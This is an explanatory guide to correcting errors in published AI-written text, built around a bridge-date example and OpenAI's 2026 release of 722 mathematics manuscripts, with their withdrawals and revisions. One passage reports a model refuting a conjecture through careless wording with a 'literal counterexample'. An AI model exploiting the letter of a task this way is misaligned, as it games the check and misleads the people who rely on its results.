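The batch in the worked example still contains 62 false claims when it is published. An audit estimates how many there are but finds only those in its sample, so some errors are discovered only when readers report them.

Suppose an article says the Aldmere Bridge opened in May 1931, and a reader writes to say that it opened in May 1937, enclosing a newspaper from that week. The article took its date from the county record, which turns out to contain a misprint. The operator then takes seven steps.

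1. Confirm the error with evidence that the original check didn't use.
2. Find every claim that depends on the false one.
3. Search for other errors with the same cause.
4. Repair each false claim or withdraw it.
5. Run the checks again on everything that changed.
6. Publish the new version alongside the old one, with a dated note explaining the difference.
7. Tell anyone known to have reused the text.

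The first step is to confirm the error report, because reports can be wrong too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared a language model's proofs with those in Heath's edition of Euclid, and two experts reviewed the errors it reported. They confirmed 26 errors but rejected the judge's reports of a missing case about cube numbers in two propositions that concern only squares. If an unconfirmed report concerns a potentially dangerous claim, such as one about a dose, the operator can hide the claim until someone has checked it.

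### Tracing dependents and shared causes

To find the claims that depend on a false one, software first collects every claim whose dependency record lists the false claim. It then adds every claim whose record lists one already collected, and repeats this step until it finds no new claims. For the bridge, this finds the age at the closure, the comparison with the Eastgate Bridge and the inference about the steel.

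The software should mark these claims for rechecking, not as false. The operator rechecks premises before conclusions. If an engineer's report shows that the steel is poor regardless of the opening date, the claims that depend on the steel being poor can stay unchanged.

A claim can also depend on work in another document. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) records such dependencies for part of a large collection of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. A claimed solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers depends on another manuscript in the collection, which draws on an unrefereed preprint from August. A mistake in the preprint could therefore undermine both manuscripts.

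To find errors with the same cause, the operator searches the source field of the dependency record. Suppose 45 claims in the batch cite the county record, and the operator checks them all and finds six more false dates. Including the opening date and the two false claims derived from it, the operator has now found nine of the 62 false claims as a result of the reader's letter. If the cause were instead a faulty prompt or one version of a model, the operator would search by the model and date in the record.

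Business Standard's *Audit finds 3,000 biomedical papers with fake citations amid AI surge* describes a much larger search of this kind. Researchers checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake, so correcting only the first one reported would have left 17.

### Editing instead of regenerating

A claim can be repaired if the correct version is known, but it is better to withdraw the claim if no repair would preserve its point. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports a system that translated a paper's 29 results into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The system proved 20 of them and refuted two that could not be repaired. Neither was a main result, so the paper's authors could remove both and keep the rest.

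Regenerating a whole article to fix one date replaces claims that have passed checks with claims that haven't. At the original error rate of 4%, a new draft with 20 claims would contain 0.8 false ones on average, while a local edit that changes four claims would introduce 0.16. Running every check again would make the new draft about as accurate as the old article, but the operator would have to check 20 claims instead of four and rebuild the dependency record.

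The model may also repeat the original error. A model that always answers 1931 will write that date again unless the prompt gives the right one. Describing the error seems to help. When the model in the Euclid study retried the 26 faulty proofs with a summary of the error to avoid, it succeeded every time. But each proof covered a single proposition, and a long article gives a model many more chances to make errors.

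For a local edit, the editor lists the planned changes, gives the model only the affected sentences and has software compare the old and new versions. A word-by-word comparison shows every change, but small ones are easy to overlook. Splitting both versions into claims makes changes in meaning easier to see.

| Old version | New version | Planned? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in May 1931. | The bridge opened in May 1937. | yes |
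| It was 88 years old at the closure. | It was 82 years old at the closure. | yes |
| It is older than the Eastgate Bridge (1934). | It is newer than the Eastgate Bridge (1934). | yes |
| Its steel probably falls short of the 1936 standard. | (deleted) | yes |
| The council closed it to lorries in September 2019. | The council closed it in September 2019. | no |

The last change is a new error, because cars could still use the bridge. The editor restores the old sentence and sends the other changes through the checks again. Claims whose wording didn't change also need rechecking if they relied on a premise that no longer holds.

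A repair can pass the checks a second time and still be wrong. Shurui Liu reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory paper over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a tool in which one AI agent proposes errors and another validates them, then found one. Liu works with the tool's developers, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

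### Keeping the old version public

The operator should keep the old version available, clearly marked as superseded, so that anyone who quoted it can see what changed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. The researchers involved admitted the mistake but deleted most of the posts, so people who had repeated the claim had no original to compare with the correction.

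A correction on the original page doesn't update copies elsewhere. For example, some of the fake biomedical references already appear in systematic reviews that doctors use. An operator can't identify every reader, but can notify websites that republish the articles and provide a list of corrections that software can read. If each article has a version number, people who cite it can check whether a correction affects them.

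### OpenAI's mathematics release

In October 2026, OpenAI had to publicly correct a large body of machine-written work. On 6 October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on GitHub, grouped into 372 families of results. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published the results it judged significant enough.

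The repository contains formal Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, and its catalogue lists the review status of these proofs as "unchecked". OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told the news site Retraction Watch that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. About 58% of the main results have no formal proof, so the representative may have been rounding or counting other kinds of checks.

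Even the label "formalized" needs to be read with care. Xie examined 38 families with prominent problems and found 19 labelled as having a formal proof of the headline result. Two of those labels were based on partial inspection, and Xie read the Lean files without running them. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library to measure the structure of the proofs, but this doesn't establish that each formal statement matches its paper.

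A mismatch of that kind had already appeared in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof differed from the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A verification label should name the version of the text it covers, because a later revision can create the same mismatch.

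On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. One of the three concerns Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry, and its title includes the date 18 September. Xie checked a better-known result on a related subject, a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for certain abelian varieties, and found that it cites none of the withdrawn manuscripts.

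OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists changes including repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation. Each withdrawn manuscript now has a note explaining the gap. The repository has a history file, and OpenAI promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the earlier ones public.

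Accounts differ on who found the errors. According to Fakti.bg's summary of the Retraction Watch report, OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, reports that the withdrawals came after experts discovered a significant error. Both could be true if outsiders reported a problem that the company was already investigating, but neither account gives enough detail to settle it.

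By 11 October the repository listed 719 manuscripts, still in 372 families. Infobae's account of 29 November mentions no withdrawals beyond the first three. Liu reports that OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it checked. This suggests that the first 17 corrections were far from complete, though it doesn't mean that 11 theorems are false, because a mistake in a proof can be repairable.

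### Reasons and objections

OpenAI said it wanted to help mathematics progress further, and it described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. An advisory group of mathematicians that it consulted had recommended publishing quickly, with details of the model, prompts and computing costs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem. OpenAI promised better citations and explanations in future releases, and funding for workshops on the results.

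Some mathematicians welcomed the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era. Others objected that OpenAI had left the checking to them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven of interest, only one of which had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes the company's approach, called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

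Alex Townsend of Cornell argued that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with formal proofs first. This seems the most practical of the objections. A complete formal proof of the same argument would have exposed the sign error, so a staged release would probably have held back the three withdrawn papers without delaying the 42% of manuscripts that were ready.

OpenAI handled a later result differently. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the 1,147-page text while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and mathematicians complained of secrecy. This complaint is compatible with the earlier one, since a company can publish a proof for inspection without announcing it as a breakthrough.

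### Why the corrections don't give an error rate

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within about a day. That figure is a poor guide to how many contain errors, because nobody could have read them all in that time. Readers also tend to choose famous problems and their own specialties, so some manuscripts may have had dozens of readers and others none. The three withdrawals came from one mistake, so they aren't independent.

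The number of corrections rises with the amount of checking. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations. The fixes equal 14% of the number of statements, but one statement may have needed several fixes, and others may have mistakes nobody has found. For their own dataset, the researchers had AI models audit all 50 statements after human review and confirmed translation mistakes in 11, or 22%. This is a proper rate for the errors such an audit can detect, because every statement was checked in the same way.

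The OpenAI figures are even harder to interpret because OpenAI left out results it judged less significant. Some of the 372 published families may also be wrong, so the success rate isn't simply 372 out of 4,000. The number of failed attempts also affects how far to trust an apparent solution. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing false proof for 2% of the other 3,600. It then has 472 apparent solutions, of which 72 (15%) are false. If it solves only 40, the same 2% rate gives 79 false proofs among 119 apparent solutions (66%).

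Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The company did something similar on a small scale in February 2026, when it shared its attempts at all ten problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to Liu, experts judged about five of the attempts correct. Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but readers at least know that the successes were out of ten problems.

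Choosing problems at random would avoid selection by the company, but the outcomes would still need careful reading. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested models on randomly sampled conjectures and examined how often the models' counterexamples exploited careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture with a single-vertex graph, which it labelled a "literal counterexample". To estimate the error rate of the manuscripts, experts would have to check a random sample of them.

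### Using the correction log

Each confirmed error can improve later checks if the operator records what went wrong. This is an entry for the bridge.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| False claim | opening date, version 1 |
| Evidence | newspaper from May 1937 |
| Cause | misprint in the county record |
| Why the checks missed it | the source lookup used the same record |
| Claims affected | three dependents, and six other dates from the record |
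| Action | dates corrected, steel claim removed, version 2 published |

**Test cases.** The operator can test a new checker by giving it the uncorrected version and seeing whether it finds the error. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a benchmark of issues in mathematics papers and notes that deliberately inserted errors can be unnatural. Logged errors avoid this problem, but the log entry has to be specific. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used authors' retraction comments as test data, and one comment said only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. An AI reviewer had questioned that lemma, but the automatic judge didn't count its criticism as an exact match. Test sets also need rejected error reports, so that a checker can't score well by flagging everything.

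**Calibration data.** Adding logged errors to a random calibration set would bias it, because the log contains only false claims. If an audit of 300 claims found two errors, adding the nine from the county record would raise the apparent error rate from 0.7% to 3.6%. The log is more useful for choosing what to label next. Here the operator would label a random sample of claims that cite local records and test whether the confidence assigned to them is too high.

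For the next batch, the operator could draw 100 of the 300 audited claims from those that cite local records and 200 from the rest, then reweight the results. The 200 claims still matter because an audit that covered only known causes of error would miss new ones.

The log should also include failed repairs. In the project behind *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), AI agents had to record every dead end, and the log listed the routes they had proved false, with the counterexamples. Later agents used the log to narrow their search for proofs.
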